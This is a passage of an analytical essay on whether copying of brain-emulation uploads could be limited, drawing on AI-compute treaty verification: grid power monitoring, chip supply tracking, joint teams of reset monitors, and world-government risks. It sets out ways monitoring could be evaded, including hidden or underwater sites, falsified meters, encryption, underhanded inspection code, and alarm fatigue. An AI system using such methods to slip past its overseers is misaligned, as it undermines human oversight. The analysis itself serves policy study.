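The best evidence on finding hidden uploads comes from research on how countries could verify limits on the computers used for AI. It suggests that the earliest uploads would be hard to hide. The 2026 memo on brain emulation gave 20,000 AI chips as its middle estimate for a single early upload. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. Only about 50 American industrial sites use enough power to conceal such a load.

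Smaller sites are harder to spot from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that 10,000 H100s need cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive equipment outside. The paper cites a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

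Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall considered sites of 16 chips, which use about 26 kilowatts with cooling, the same as 20 households. They run day and night, and few buildings use power so steadily. Cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole electricity at about 4,000 sites of roughly this size. The utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded.

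An operator could instead hide the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal 16 chips this way. If a secret AI project needed 130 such sites, inspectors would need to visit fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

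Inspectors would have a harder task with uploads, because hidden uploads need not be part of one large project, and a single site could preserve a banned lineage. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one such site among 235,000 within two years, inspectors would need to visit about 112,000 sites a year, even if they never overlooked anything.

Better hardware would make uploads even easier to hide. Hanson estimated in 1994 that an upload built from molecular-scale computers might run at about 260 times human speed on 16 watts. At that rate, 1,000 uploads would use as much electricity as 16 H100s, excluding cooling. A saved state needs no power until someone starts it, so monitoring electricity use cannot reveal a hidden archive.

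Parshall excluded sites that generate their own electricity and assumed that inspectors can trust the meters. A government hiding uploads from other governments could build its own power plants and falsify the readings. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also expect inspectors to struggle with underwater data centers and other well-guarded hidden sites. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train leading AI models. A small lineage of uploads could run on a much smaller site.

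### Controlling the supply of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory onward, because small, scattered groups of them are so hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also think it is easier to control the supply of chips than to find hidden sites. One company makes almost all advanced logic chips, three make the fast memory those chips need, and another makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

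Enforcement is weaker for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of 20.2 million AI chips may be unaccounted for. If each early upload needed 20,000 chips, a million chips would run about 50 of them.

A hidden stock of hardware that cannot grow would soon matter little, because in an economy that doubles monthly, total hardware would be almost 17 million times larger after two years. The share of new chips that go missing is more important. If one in 1,000 goes missing, hidden uploads would end up with about 0.1 percent of all hardware, however eager they are to multiply. To take over, they would have to steal a growing share of production or make chips themselves.

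Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for advanced AI chips in the next few years, but that may not hold in an upload economy. Hanson's forecast that such an economy would double every month depends on factories that can reproduce their own equipment within a few months. If many owners had such factories, inspectors could no longer control the supply by watching a handful of companies.

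### Checking what a computer is running

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to learn what each one is running. Hanson warned that people might use cryptography to hide uploading and copying, even from a world government. An inspector who sees only encrypted data may be unable to tell whether a chip is running an unlicensed upload or a weather forecast.

Parshall cites research that used the rhythm of a building's power draw to distinguish training an AI model from running one. But an unlicensed copy of an upload would draw power in the same way as a licensed one, so this method could at best show that uploads were present.

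Other methods from AI verification would be hard to apply to minds. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors rerun declared computations to check the results and switch off hardware they cannot verify. To rerun an upload's day, inspectors would have to create another upload to live through it, and switching off the hardware would stop every upload running on it.

Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he says this requires strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage". He also describes how uploads could make surveillance less intrusive. A police officer could send a short-lived copy to examine private records and report only whether it found a crime. The copy would then end, and everything else it had learned would be lost.

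Surveillance also slows growth. Shulman imagined a government assigning one trusted copy to watch each of its other residents. If a watcher costs as much to run as a worker, half of the population's hardware produces nothing. If this halves growth, a rival with 1 percent of the world's wealth catches up in 13 months. With one watcher for every 39 workers, growth falls by 2.5 percent and the rival needs 265 months, but each watcher can give each worker very little attention.

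### Joint teams of monitors

Governments may refuse treaty inspections because inspectors checking compliance also learn military secrets. Shulman proposed a solution that only uploads could use. Two powers that distrust each other would each supply copied uploads to a joint monitoring team, which would run inside a program whose code both sides could read. All members would see the same video and sensor feeds, and any member could independently alert the outside world to a violation.

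Messages would be short and public, so that no monitor could send secrets home in code. Both sides would regularly return the monitors to their saved states, which would erase their memory of what they had seen. Each power could then admit monitors without giving its rival information to use in an attack. Shulman thought that more powers could join until the system became a singleton.

The weakest point is the program that holds the monitors. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write nuclear weapons inspection code that looked sound but contained a hidden cheat. The winning program changed how much data the detector analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Both sides can read the code and still miss such a trick, and whoever owns the building could tamper with the computers.

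A monitor that is reset each night forgets everything, so it cannot notice a change that takes a month, such as a slow diversion of chips. The team could keep notes, but detailed notes would bring back the danger that the resets were meant to remove.

Short messages also make false alarms hard to judge. If a billion monitors each raise a false alarm once in a million shifts, there will be 1,000 false alarms every shift. A power that wanted to cheat could wait until everyone had learned to ignore the alarms. Monitors copied from one mind state would also share its weaknesses, so a story that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

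These faults matter most when one undetected violation could decide the contest. Joint teams seem better suited to factories and large data centers, where cheating takes a long time and leaves physical evidence that monitors can check again after a reset.

### Three conditions that could stop competition

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He names three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defense over attack.

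If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who gives each of these a 50 percent chance should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 percent or more, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. The figure could be higher because a world government might exist but fail to use its power over selection.

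Uploads could help someone create a world government. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among uploads, because rulers can run faster and put short-lived copies in positions of trust. A country that led in uploads might also outgrow and conquer the rest, although several countries could start growing rapidly at once. Voluntary agreement may be too slow. If governments needed ten years to negotiate a common rule, the rival that started at 1 percent would have caught up with any group whose own version of the rule slowed its growth by 6 percent or more.

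A ban that fails could be worse than no ban. Hanson argued that if politics only delays uploads, the supporting technology will be more mature when they arrive, so the change will be more sudden and the risk of military and social instability will be greater.

Many parties can coordinate without a government. Assadi gives the example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licenses and dividing the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved over by one each day, and enforced the system themselves. Limits on copying uploads would probably be harder to enforce, because fishers can see a boat in the wrong place, while an upload might copy itself in secret and double its numbers every month.

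Uploads could make it easier to show good faith. Hanson describes a sealed computer, called a "safe", that holds a copy of each negotiator. Inside, one copy can tell the other its secrets, and the safe then releases only a yes or no. This could convince a rival that a government is sincere now, but it could not guarantee that the government will want the same things after another thousand subjective years.

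Countries could also deposit large sums and lose them if they broke the treaty, as in a climate policy proposal that Assadi describes. In an economy that doubles monthly, a deposit of a tenth of a country's wealth would be worth about 0.003 percent of the country's wealth after a year unless it earned a return. The treaty would therefore need a trustworthy holder that could invest the deposits at the going rate.

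A shared moral code might be enough if most people enforced it. *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a later paper by Bostrom, describes a code whose followers favor one another, and counts it as a singleton if it spreads far enough. Lineages might, for example, sell hardware only to others that limit their copying. This would work only as long as lineages that broke the code lost more in trade than they gained in growth, and others could check who was following it.

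A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its rivals. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including those of the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection ended when ships improved. Nuclear weapons might protect a small power better than distance does. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it a far larger share of South Korea's influence than that.

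Neither kind of protection suits uploads well, because thieves could reach their saved states through computer networks. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi suggested that minds good at cyberattacks might be copied more. Defenses would then have to withstand attackers whose skills were improving through competition. Even a perfect defense would not stop faster rivals from taking resources that nobody had claimed yet.

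Coordination looks like the most achievable of the three conditions at the start, when early uploads need large sites and a few companies make the chips. It becomes harder as hardware improves and more factories are built.

### Whether a world government would decay

Hanson doubts that planning can replace competition for long. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he observes that people usually explain the broad course of history by competition but imagine hopeful futures as the result of design. He expects any world government strong enough to manage competition to "rot" and eventually drag civilization down with it. He also expects such a government to prevent people from settling other stars, because distant colonies could become competitors.

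Bostrom thought a singleton could let colonists leave if each had a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. The singleton could postpone settlement until it had the technology to ensure this. Exact copying makes the idea more plausible for uploads than for humans, but values could still drift over millions of years.

Saved states also weaken part of Hanson's argument. Institutions change partly because their members die and successors want different things, but a government of uploads could restart the officials who founded it. Its laws could still grow more complicated, however, and as conditions changed, officials restarted from an old saved state would understand them less and less. The decay of companies and legal systems gives some reason to expect a world government to decay too, but is little help in estimating how long that would take.

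A commenter on Hanson's essay replied that nuclear weapons have made competition between countries too dangerous to continue. That is a good reason to limit war, but limiting war requires much less control than deciding which minds may multiply.

### When the enforcer becomes the danger

A world government could fail by decaying, but also by lasting too long. Shulman noted that a police force of loyal copies could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". An upload dictator need not age as human dictators do, and could staff the army with copies of one obedient soldier instead of depending on soldiers who may disobey.

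Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argued that a worldwide tyranny could be unusually stable. With no freer countries for comparison, even its rulers would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. They could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might help them stay in power.

Small risks add up if nobody can reverse the result. If a world government has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance that it does so within a century is 63 percent. If the risk depends on how much time officials have to plot, officials who are fast uploads could experience that century in weeks, leaving humans little time to notice a problem.

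Bostrom acknowledged the danger of a permanent oppressive regime. He suggested that a singleton could be a minimal structure that enforces a few basic laws and otherwise leaves people alone. For uploads, controlling chip factories would be closer to that minimal structure than a system that reads minds. But a government that knows less about what runs on the chips can enforce fewer rules.

The singleton might also arrive too late. Shulman thought competition could give uploads "quite inhuman values" before they created one, in which case the singleton would protect the winners of the competition it was supposed to prevent.

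Enforcers could also favor their own copies. Hanson expects favoritism within lineages to cause more trouble than family favoritism does today. Suppose the lineage that supplies the inspectors owns 1 percent of the world's wealth and secretly exempts itself from a rule that halves everyone else's growth rate. If its wealth doubles monthly, it will own half of the world's wealth in about 13 months. Choosing inspectors from rival lineages would make the exemption harder to hide, unless the rivals agreed to share it.
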